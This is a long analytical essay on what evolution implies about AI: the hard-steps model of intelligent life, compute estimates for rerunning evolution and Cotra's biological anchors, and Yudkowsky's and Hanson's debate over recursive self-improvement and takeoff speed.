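The selection effect guarantees only that everything human intelligence required evolved at least once, so cases where some of it evolved more than once are real evidence of how likely it was to evolve. Moravec gave these cases a lot of weight. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from those of humans about 300 million years ago. A crow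 named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Getting from a worm's nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore can't be very improbable, at least on a planet like Earth.

Shulman and Bostrom point out several gaps in this evidence. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and the first nervous system might have been a fluke. That ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that made clever brains possible later. Eyes are a precedent, since they evolved many times but always use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The brains of octopuses and crows may also work in ways that don't scale up to human abilities, just as people can't easily extend a chess program to other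 tasks.

The largest gap is between these animals and humans, because human-level intelligence seems to have evolved only once. But humans may have kept it from evolving again, since they occupy the niche for a dominant tool-user, and every other human species is extinct. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, humans would probably have no equals even if intelligence evolved easily. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, add that nearly every ability behind human technology, including tool use, abstraction and passing on learned behaviour, also exists in other species to some degree.

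### The lockpickers

The timing of human evolution is another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about 5 billion years to appear on Earth, while the Sun's main lifespan is about 10 billion. Evolution and the aging of stars are largely unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it typically took much less time, humans should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer than any star lasts. If so, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do tend to produce it late. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* uses the same reasoning with a more recent estimate, that complex life on Earth may have less than a billion years left.

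Carter suggested that evolution had to get through a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the time available. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about lockpickers, adapted from Hanson. Many people each have five hours to open five locks, one after another. Each lock takes much longer than that on average, perhaps ten hours for one and a hundred for another. Nearly everyone fails, but for the few who succeed, the locks tend to open at roughly equal intervals, and the hundred-hour lock takes no longer than the ten-hour lock.

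This sounds wrong, but a very hard lock has a small and almost constant chance of opening in any given minute. If it did open in time, it was about equally likely to do so in any of the minutes available. Making the lock harder makes success rarer without changing when the successes happen. With n hard steps and a total time T, the average for the successful cases is

time of step m = m × T / (n + 1)

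The five locks therefore open about 50 minutes apart, with about 50 minutes left at the end. Because the time left is about as long as the other gaps, it helps indicate the number of steps. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) applies this to Earth. With n hard steps, the last should happen about n/(n + 1) of the way through the planet's habitable period. If humans appeared 80% of the way through, that gives four hard steps. Carter's longer habitable period gives only one.

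The same model makes a long series of lucky accidents very unlikely. The chance of completing n hard steps within a given time is proportional to the nth power of that time, so of the planets that ever succeed, about 0.8^n do so in the first 80% of their habitable period. That is 21% for seven steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred. If Earth will stay habitable longer than people thought, as *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) proposes, the number of hard steps is probably even smaller.

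However, the timing limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A step with odds of one in 10^1000 would leave the same record as one with odds of one in a hundred. Carter's model therefore can't rule out that intelligence is extremely rare. It can only show that a few steps account for most of the failures to evolve it on other planets.

### Was the step from ape to human a hard one?

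For AI, it matters a lot where the hard steps in evolution were. If the hard step was the origin of life or of complex cells, it may not affect engineers, who, as Yudkowsky notes, don't seem to have had comparable trouble making complex things out of complex parts. A hard step between apes and humans would be more worrying, because it might involve whatever makes general intelligence work.

Yudkowsky thinks the six million years or so since humans and chimpanzees separated are too short to contain a hard step. Suppose the step required a brain like a chimpanzee's, which no animal had before the split. Earth had about 1.1 billion years of habitability left at that point. If the step was hard but happened in time, it was about equally likely to happen at any point in that period, so the chance that it came within the first six million years is only about 0.5%. For the 50 million years or so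 since humans' mouse-like ancestors, the same calculation gives about 4%, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a hard step there is improbable but not quite impossible. Shulman and Bostrom draw the weaker conclusion that at most one hard step has happened since the split from chimpanzees.

The weaker conclusion seems safer, because the calculation depends on when we start counting. Apes may have become human quickly, but Watson counts the human step as a hard one because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. On that view, evolution took 500 million of the about 1.6 billion years available to produce one, which isn't suspiciously quick.

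Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, also think that the human step was hard. They argue that two thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language, were much harder than the rest. Each needed both a code and something to interpret it, and neither part was much use without the other. For example, genes specify the molecular machinery that reads genes. They suggest that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths gets through such a bottleneck. They present this as a conjecture based on game-theoretic models. Even if it is right, it is less discouraging for AI than it looks, because engineers didn't have to get language started and could train their models on text that people had already written.

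Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps at all. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People consider these steps improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues give three other possible reasons for that:

- The first success may have used up the opportunity. For example, the first microbes that produced oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were starting to evolve the same ability.
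- A success may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Life could probably not start again in the oxygen-rich air that living things have since created.
- The step may have happened several times without leaving evidence. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own equivalent of a plant's chloroplasts around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

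They explain the late arrival of humans by how long the Earth took to become suitable for them, for instance by building up enough oxygen. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Watson accepts part of their case. When he adds 1.5 billion years of delay in which the next step could not yet happen, his estimate falls from four hard steps to two or three, including the human one. Astronomers may eventually help settle this. If there were no hard steps, most planets where life begins should develop oxygen-rich atmospheres, provided they stay habitable long enough. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly find no such atmospheres.

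### From evolution's difficulties to engineers' difficulties

The argument from problem difficulty still needs evidence that intelligence won't be extremely hard for engineers to build, even if it was easy for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this evidence has to come from how good engineers are at solving problems, not from evolution. They add that someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

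Yudkowsky thinks evolution's success is strong evidence that engineers can build human-level AI. Because engineers have foresight, he expects each improvement to be no harder for them to find than it was for natural selection, and sometimes much easier, as with wheels. This seems right as a general tendency, but natural selection had far more time and could test every design in the real world automatically. A problem that blind search has solved, such as fast running on four legs, may still take engineers a long time.

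What was hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers, because they can study the human brain as a finished example and evolution had no such example. Chalmers relies on this example in a separate argument that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would be AI. His argument would be just as strong if the odds of human brains evolving had been one in 10^1000. The selection effect therefore weakens the evolutionary argument but gives little reason to think that AI is impossible.

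### Rerunning evolution on a computer

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on an estimate of how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom count only the activity of nervous systems, without trying to simulate cells or landscapes. They treat this activity as a rough measure of the computation needed to test how well each animal's brain works.

There are about 10^19 insects in the world. If each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10^24. Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. They then suppose that a computer simulates a billion years of this in a single year, so it has to run a billion times faster than life. The result depends on how much detail the simulation of each neuron needs:

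| Type of simulation | Operations per second for each neuron | Computer speed needed (operations per second) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons with many separate compartments | 10^10 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^51 |

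Each speed in the third column is 10^25 neurons multiplied by the operations per neuron and by a billion. Each total is that speed multiplied by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a slip, because the same inputs give 10^34. The correction also better fits their claim that even a century of progress in computing would not close the gap. At the rate they assume, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, a century would take the fastest computer of the time from 10^16 operations per second to about 10^31. That would just reach the lower figure as printed, but it would be a thousand times too slow for 10^34.

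The true requirement could be much lower than any of these figures. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it drove other changes, such as the competing adaptations of parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring. A programmer could avoid a lot of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether that would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The requirement would instead rise if the simulated animals needed a realistic world. They concluded that this version of the argument probably fails unless very large savings are possible.

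### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a similar total in a report on when AI would transform the world. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI by comparing it with several biological quantities, or "anchors". The largest, the evolution anchor, was the computation done by all the nervous systems in human evolutionary history. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs around 10^4 operations per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over about 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 operations.

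That estimate is very close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, and both imply 10^25 operations per second across all living animals. Both rely on very rough guesses about how much computation a small nervous system does, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would reduce the requirement to about 10^36 operations by 2100. After weighing all the anchors, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors*.

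*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects estimates from critics who think the evolution anchor is too low or too high. Selection effects might raise it by up to a factor of a million, because evolution may have needed many planets to succeed once. Simulating the Earth's environment as well might take 10^45 operations, or 10^60 if the simulation had to include every molecule. But evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that engineers could probably succeed with far less computation.

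Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach and expected AI sooner. He called estimates like this a trick that never works, and thought they were very little help in predicting when AI would arrive. According to Alexander's summary in *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky thinks that if any biological comparison fits the training of an AI, it lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution finds good designs by blind chance, whereas a child's brain is already an intelligent learner that learns as much as it can from experience. Yudkowsky expected new methods to make AI training more like childhood and less like evolution, so that it would need less computation.

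The numbers support his complaint that the anchors don't narrow things down much. A human brain has just under 10^11 neurons, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds. At the lowest rate in the table, one operation per neuron per second, growing up takes about 10^20 operations, compared with 3 × 10^41 for evolution, so the requirement could fall anywhere across about 21 orders of magnitude. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, credits Cotra with being right about the importance of scale and about the AI boom, but considers a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer plausible.

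### What the largest training runs show

Leading AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so the estimate here is deliberately generous. A million chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second for 100 days, would perform about 10^28 operations, which is probably more than any training run of 2026 used. Even this total is about ten trillion times smaller than the evolution anchor, and the gap is many orders of magnitude larger for the more detailed simulations in the table. Yet AI systems can now write software and prove new mathematical theorems at a professional level, though they are still worse than people at some other work.

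Engineers can reproduce many of the abilities of human brains with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used. This is much better evidence that human-level AI is feasible than anything in the fossil record.

The gap doesn't measure how much better gradient descent is than natural selection, though. AI models learn from human text, which contains languages, facts, proofs and worked examples that evolved brains took thousands of years to produce. Evolution started without any of this. A fair comparison would need an AI of similar breadth that had learned without anything made by people, and nobody has built one. The figure for a training run also leaves out earlier failed experiments and the engineers' own thinking.

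The figure for evolution is misleading too, because it includes everything that nervous systems did, which was mostly finding food, avoiding predators and keeping bodies running. Each life provided very little information for selection, which depended only on how many offspring the animal left. The ratio of ten trillion therefore compares two very different kinds of total, and nobody knows how much of it is due to foresight.

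### Feasibility and speed

The evolutionary argument doesn't imply that progress will be fast once AI reaches human level. Chalmers uses it only for the first of three claims, that there will be human-level AI. He argues separately that AI more intelligent than any human would follow, and then AI far beyond that. The last claim depends mainly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer can design proportionately more intelligent systems. Evolution doesn't directly test this thesis, because natural selection didn't become more intelligent when it produced more intelligent animals.

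His example of brain simulation shows that engineers could reach human-level AI without being able to improve on it quickly. If they copied a human brain into software, they would have human-level AI, but making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent. They would need some other method to go further, and the fact that brains evolved doesn't show whether finding one would take a week or a century.

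## The argument from evolution to rapid self-improvement

For evidence about speed, Yudkowsky turned to the pace of human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky considers how much intelligence a given amount of natural selection bought at different stages of hominid history, meaning the history of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. His argument has five steps:

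1. Natural selection acted on hominid brains with roughly steady pressure.
2. Hominid intelligence rose at a steady or increasing rate.
3. So improvements did not get much harder to find as brains got better.
4. Engineers find improvements more easily than natural selection does.
5. So a mind that works on its own design should improve faster and faster.

If each improvement had taken ten times as much selection as the last, hominid evolution should have slowed drastically. Yudkowsky points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Current fossil dates support this. *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, appeared about 4.2 million years ago, followed by *Homo erectus* about 2 million years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago. The steps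 therefore took roughly 2.2 and 1.7 million years. He admits that named species are arbitrary markers, and that the comparison means little unless the two steps were of similar size.

### Folding the curve in on itself

Yudkowsky notes that evolution produced the intelligence of *Homo erectus* but did not use it to find further changes to DNA. An AI that designs AI would use each improvement to look for the next one. He calls this "folding in" the curve, because the output of the process becomes its input.

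Reinvesting interest has the same effect. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5% reinvests 80% of the interest each year, so the investment grows by 4% a year. After 50 years it is worth about $711,000. If the investor instead put $4,000 of interest in a drawer every year, the total would be $300,000, even though the bonds pay the same rate.

Yudkowsky also gives a deliberately naive example from computing. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5 and so on, and computers would become infinitely fast after 36 months. He doesn't take this literally, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. But he thinks it would be very strange if progress continued at the old rate once the researchers were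 speeding up too.

### Four possible curves

Let P be the total amount of optimisation that has gone into a mind, and I(P) the intelligence that results. Under steady natural selection, P grows at a constant rate c. Under self-improvement, it grows at a rate proportional to the mind's own intelligence:

natural selection: dP/dt = c

self-improvement: dP/dt = k × I(P)

What happens next depends on the shape of I(P). The table shows how long intelligence takes to double once, twice and three times, starting from 1, with c and k both set to 1 and time in arbitrary units.

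| I(P) | Successive doublings under steady selection | Successive doublings under self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| P² | 0.41, 0.59, 0.83 | 0.29, 0.21, 0.15 |
| P | 1, 2, 4 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| √P | 3, 12, 48 | 2, 4, 8 |
| ln P | 4.7, 47, 2,926 | 3.1, 15, 421 |

Folding in speeds up progress on every curve, but it doesn't always make progress accelerate. If I = P, intelligence grows exponentially. If I = P², each doubling is quicker than the last, and the doubling times add up to 1, so intelligence becomes infinite after one unit of time. If I = √P, intelligence rises at a constant rate, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If I = ln P, intelligence barely rises.

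Steps 2 and 3 of the argument are meant to establish that the real curve is at least as steep as I = P. In general, if I = P^a, then self-improvement gives

dI/dt ∝ I^r, where r = 2 − 1/a

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses equations of this form. When r is above 1, the equation predicts infinite intelligence at a definite date. Something would stop the real process before then, but the equation could still describe much of the growth well. The paper also notes that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, for example when the rate of improvement is proportional to A log A, where A is the AI's capability.

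In the second equation, the variable I is a rate of design work, so it has to measure how good a mind is at improving minds. No hominid before the last century did anything like AI research, so even a perfect record of hominid intelligence would have to be converted into this unit. The equations leave out this conversion, which could bend the curve of intelligence over time upward or downward.

### Stall or break through

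Yudkowsky predicts that a mind trying to improve itself without outside help will either get stuck or take off. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, gets stuck when it optimises its own code. It becomes faster once, but running it again produces the same changes and no further gain. An AI that is good enough at research would find new improvements each time. In his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky calls the gap between these outcomes a narrow "keyhole", because a mind would need just the right law of diminishing returns to land between them.

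The equations don't support such a narrow gap. If I = P^(2/3), for example, then r is ½ and intelligence eventually grows in proportion to the square of time. The mind never gets stuck, but each doubling takes longer than the last. For every value of a between ½ and 1, growth continues but is slower than exponential. The gap looks narrow only if "soft takeoff" means exactly exponential growth.

A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* raised a different objection, that the constant in the growth equation can have any value. If I = P and k is 1 per year, intelligence doubles about every eight months. If k is 0.01 per year, it doubles every 69 years. The curve has the same shape in both cases, and human evolution provides no estimate of k, since no hominid redesigned its own brain. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint in the same discussion that people would experience only a tiny part of the range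 of possible speeds as gradual, so an AI will probably improve much more slowly or much faster than that. This is reasonable if people know nothing about k. But people will do most of the early work on AI, as another commenter pointed out, so its speed will at first depend on how fast they work.

One of Yudkowsky's own illustrations shows how much the time scale can vary. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products. If prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost instantly, had given the same factor of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled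 every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

In AI development, the corresponding delay is the time between one system and the better one it helps to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time and argues that most models neglect it. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. In the example of researchers running on their own computers, suppose each new generation of chips takes at least six months to build. The first two doublings then take 18 and 9 months, and later ones take 6 months each, so growth becomes exponential, though still very fast.

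Yudkowsky expects short delays, because an AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for anyone to build a factory. He grants that experiments might slow it down. Astronomers who thought twice as fast, he says, might still be limited by telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so the researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is the bottleneck in most fields.

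He is also unsure how capable an AI has to be before it can rapidly improve itself. He suggests that mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice. He also thinks that if a fast AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't improve on its own design, people couldn't either. He guesses that the threshold lies somewhere between an optimising compiler and that AI, which is an enormous range.

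### Bigger brains

Most of the direct evidence for step 2 is brain size. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzees'. Yudkowsky describes the growth of hominid brains as linear or moderately faster than linear, and the fossils broadly fit this. The brain of *Australopithecus afarensis* averaged around 450 cubic centimetres a little over 3 million years ago. Early African *Homo erectus* had around 850 by 1.6 million years ago, and people today have around 1,350. Brains grew by about 400 cubic centimetres in the first half of this period and 500 in the second, but percentage growth fell from 89% to 59%. Nobody knows whether absolute or percentage growth is the better guide to intelligence, so it is unclear whether the trend speeds up or slows down.

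Brain size did not increase steadily in every branch of the human family. *Homo naledi* was living in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago with a brain of about 500 to 600 cubic centimetres. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres and survived until at least 60,000 years ago. Larger brains evidently were not an advantage everywhere. However, Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and evolved much of that size separately, so continued growth was not a fluke of a single lineage.

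Yudkowsky thinks humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees mostly because of better "algorithms", meaning better ways of processing information, rather than larger brains. Evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly, so he argues that if size were enough, humans would have evolved much sooner. He uses brain size as indirect evidence. *New report*, his post announcing the paper, presents this as an idea that readers won't have met before.

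Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominid brains that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain takes about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with only 19%. If extra thinking were of little further use, selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. Hominid brains grew instead. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox: when lighting becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

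This argument overlooks that brains can evolve to be larger either because the benefit of more brain tissue rises or because its drawbacks shrink. Anthropologists have long proposed that meat, cooking and a smaller gut left hominids with more energy to spare. In that case, brains could have grown without any improvement in their algorithms. Brain tissue must still have been a better use for the extra energy than more muscle or a stronger immune system, so the returns to larger brains can't have been falling very steeply, but this doesn't show that they were rising.

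The evidence counts against the extreme view that every steady gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in computing hardware. Hominids became far more capable with three or four times as much brain, and Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann did not need a brain even twice the normal size. Neither fact settles how much an AI would gain from more hardware. Difficult births may have limited human head size, which would explain why brains stopped growing even if larger ones would have been more intelligent.

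### A lower limit on each mutation

Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't rely on brain size. He argues that hominid evolution should have almost stopped if improvements to the brain had become steadily less valuable, because mutations with smaller advantages are less likely to spread.

A rough calculation supports him. If the advantage of a typical helpful mutation falls to a tenth of what it was, each new helpful mutation is a tenth as likely to spread and adds a tenth as much to fitness if it does. With the same supply of mutations, fitness then rises a hundredth as fast. It could keep rising at the old rate only if helpful mutations became a hundred times as common, and there is no obvious reason they should.

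But this limit applies to fitness, not intelligence. A mutation's advantage depends on how much it improves thinking, multiplied by how much better thinking helps its carriers reproduce. If the second factor rises tenfold, the first can fall tenfold and the mutation will spread just as easily. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection could raise the second factor. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals brings a large reproductive advantage. An AI working on a problem in biology gets no similar benefit from being slightly better than another AI. He responds that people should discount the evolutionary evidence to the extent that sexual selection was at work, but nobody knows how large the discount should be.

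### Whether the pressure was steady

Step 1 may also be wrong. Yudkowsky thinks selection on intelligence almost certainly became stronger during hominid evolution. Competition between people depends much more on who has the better brain than competition between scorpions does, which may depend on armour. So as hominids did more with their brains, selection would have concentrated more on intelligence.

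Suppose intelligence rose linearly over time, but selection on it also strengthened linearly, starting from almost nothing. Total selection (P) then grew as the square of time, so intelligence (I) was proportional to √P. If intelligence instead rose as the square of time, it was proportional to P. In the table, I = P gives doublings of constant length, while I = √P gives doublings that take 2, 4 and 8 units of time. We can't tell from fossil skulls which case is right, because nobody knows how to convert brain size into intelligence.

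Yudkowsky considers a more extreme version, in which selection on brains became a thousand times as strong after *Homo erectus* appeared. The last 1.8 million years could then have contained as much selection on brains as all earlier animal evolution. He has two main replies. The first is that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with some adjustments, rather than the new organ that so much selection might have built. The second is that many of the changes needed for a new organ would have had to wait for earlier ones, however strong the selection, and only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees.

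This is a good argument against an enormous increase in the number of major redesigns, but a weaker one against a moderate increase in selection on many small, independent changes, which can spread at the same time. Even a moderate increase is enough to make the relationship flatter than I = P.

His other reply is that more selection should have produced a larger mental gap between humans and chimpanzees, so anyone who proposes a great deal of extra selection should expect the gap to be vast. That seems right, but a vast gap that took a great deal of selection is no evidence that the next gap would take little optimisation.

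Yudkowsky also argues from humans' lack of competitors. Millions of species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of all the others. If intelligence got rapidly harder to improve, he says, the leading species should have slowed down and let others catch up, but no other species is close to humans. Fossils weaken this argument. Several human species were alive as recently as 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals, who made sophisticated tools and controlled fire, were much closer competitors than chimpanzees are. Humans have no near rivals today partly because those species died out.

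### Gains that come only once

Even if greater intelligence brought large gains during hominid evolution, further increases may not bring similar gains. Language let people pass on knowledge, so discoveries accumulated over generations. The change from accumulating almost no knowledge to accumulating some can happen only once in a species. If that change explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, it would be a mistake to expect a similar jump from the next improvement in brains or software.

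Yudkowsky argues both sides of this objection. He first replies that humans may be only just past the threshold. People share knowledge through speech and writing, and new scientists spend years learning what older ones already know. AIs could copy complete skills between systems and run thousands of copies of the best researcher. If people are 1% of the way to perfect sharing, most of the benefit may still be ahead.

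But he then points out that the first 1% could be worth more than the other 99%. A thousand people who can build on one another's discoveries, even very inefficiently, might achieve more than a hundred million who each start from nothing. It doesn't follow that a thousand people who share discoveries perfectly would achieve more than a hundred million who share them inefficiently. He replies that the printing press only made sharing more efficient, yet the returns that followed seem to have been greater than those from speech or writing.

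A similar objection is that humans may have crossed a line beyond which a mind can understand anything, since people can grasp ideas that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number 37. Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing, because many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. A patient and immortal person could in principle simulate von Neumann step by step with pencil and paper and still not understand the mathematics.

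His general answer is that every improvement happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but new ones keep coming. He finds it implausible that humans, a very young species, have already passed every important threshold. People can't add to their brains, edit how they think or follow a billion logical steps without an error, but software can do versions of all three.

This makes further large gains plausible. The original argument was that past progress fits a smooth curve, which should continue into the future. But if a few special thresholds produced most of the gains, there was no smooth curve to extend, and the case for rapid progress depends instead on what software can do that brains can't.

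### Whether engineers face the same curve

Step 4 connects the evolutionary curve to AI. Yudkowsky admits that the curve for engineers could have a different shape, even if foresight makes every stage easier for them than it was for natural selection. The early stages could be far easier and the later ones only slightly easier.

For example, he says he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to *Homo erectus*, but less than two million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so he compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and expects that engineers who could bake the cake would not have much trouble adding the icing.

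He mentions one way it could happen. Engineers might match the abilities of *Homo erectus* without building anything resembling its brain, and their methods might then fail to extend to human abilities. AI has gained abilities in a different order from animals. Mammals ran well long before anyone did mathematics, but computer systems now prove new theorems while engineers still can't build a four-legged robot that runs as fast as the fastest mammals. So a stage that took evolution little time may take engineers a long time, or the reverse.

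This undermines the use of hominid evolution to predict how AI will progress just above human level. Yudkowsky can still make the weaker claim that there is no known reason for improvement to suddenly become harder just as AI matches people. He adds that human minds have obvious room for improvement. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and the brains that write software evolved for different work. Both points are reasonable, and neither depends on how fast hominids evolved.

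### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson's objection concerns where improvements come from more than how hard it is to improve minds. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he argues that a single AI could race ahead of everyone else only if progress came in unusually large lumps. Research on innovation has generally found that most of the value comes from many small advances. Each project makes only a small share of these advances, so it depends heavily on those made by other projects.

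In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that organisms, like industrial economies, improve through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to be similar. He also reads the research on human origins as evidence that language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain rather than a new kind of brain. *What are reasonable AI fears* quotes his later statement that large jumps, techniques that improve abilities of all kinds, and powerful techniques that stay secret for long are quite rare.

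Hanson expects change that is fast by ordinary standards. He sees history as long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate, most recently with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he says he thinks another transition is likely within the next few centuries. It would last about a decade, after which the world economy would double every few months or faster, compared with about every 15 years now. He expects the whole economy to speed up together, without any single AI getting far ahead of the rest.

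Yudkowsky replies that past growth rates are a poor guide to future ones once their cause changes. He borrows this point from the economist Robert Lucas. By the 1970s, economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But when the US central bank tried to exploit the pattern, companies and workers came to expect inflation and the pattern broke down. Everyone who contributed to past economic growth had a human brain, so Yudkowsky thinks we can't extrapolate from past growth to researchers with faster, larger or better-designed minds.

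He also complains that everyone picks a different historical comparison. Hanson chose economic transitions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the growth of computing power, and one online critic chose past predictions of a new world, none of which had come true. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to hominid evolution, which is another such comparison.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about copying. Hanson's main scenario involved software copies of human brains, which would greatly increase the number of workers. Yudkowsky thinks better minds would matter more than additional ones, since no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a human. He also cites a 1999 online chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who chose their moves by vote. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which weakens the example considerably.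 Hanson replied that he had left better minds out of his model to keep it simple, not because he thought they were unimportant.

Whether one AI could get far ahead depends largely on how easily improvements spread. Yudkowsky contrasts economies with species. When he was writing, China's economy was growing about 8% a year and Australia's about 3%, because China could import knowledge that richer countries already had. Chimpanzees never caught up with hominids, because useful hominid mutations could not spread to them. He expected AI projects to be more like species, because their designs would differ so much that an improvement to one would be of little use to another, and because the leaders would keep their best methods secret.

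He was right about much of the secrecy, but the designs have turned out similar. Most leading AI systems are now large neural networks that companies train in much the same way, so a method that works for one usually helps the others. Hanson had predicted this kind of convergence. Yudkowsky had partly conceded the point in 2013, after he saw chess programs improve faster once their developers began to share code. But he still argued that if the returns on self-improvement were high enough, even a short lead would be decisive. For example, if a trick led to overwhelming ability within five seconds, competitors would be unlikely to find it in that time.

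Small innovations can add up quickly. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the training time to a fifteenth by combining 21 changes, an average speed-up of about 14% each. An AI that found such changes much faster than people do could bring about a fast takeoff without any large breakthrough. Hanson's evidence about innovation supports the idea that many projects would take part more strongly than the idea that progress would be slow.

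## What the jump from apes to humans shows

The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs, while humans have landed on the Moon. Yet the two brains share most of their structures, and ours is only three to four times as large. Natural selection had shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years without producing an animal capable of anything like science, and then a fairly small change seems to have made our ancestors enormously more capable. If intelligence generally works like this, an AI could also go from limited to extremely capable after one more modest improvement.

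Yudkowsky's argument about hominid brains mainly concerned how hard each improvement was to find. The ape comparison raises the separate question of how much difference an improvement makes once it has been found.

Much of the gap between humans and other apes opened after human brains had reached roughly their present size. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that humans may already have stood out a little from chimpanzees 100,000 years ago, but started to pool the knowledge of millions of individuals only very recently. So the jump includes both a change in brains over millions of years and a much faster growth of knowledge while brains hardly changed.

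### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favoured skill at it. Selection favoured finding food, avoiding predators and handling rivals, and the abilities these require overlap only slightly with those that science needs. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at inventing things or learning from each other, but that never spread because they brought no extra offspring at the time. Once circumstances changed and selection did favour such abilities, they could improve quickly.

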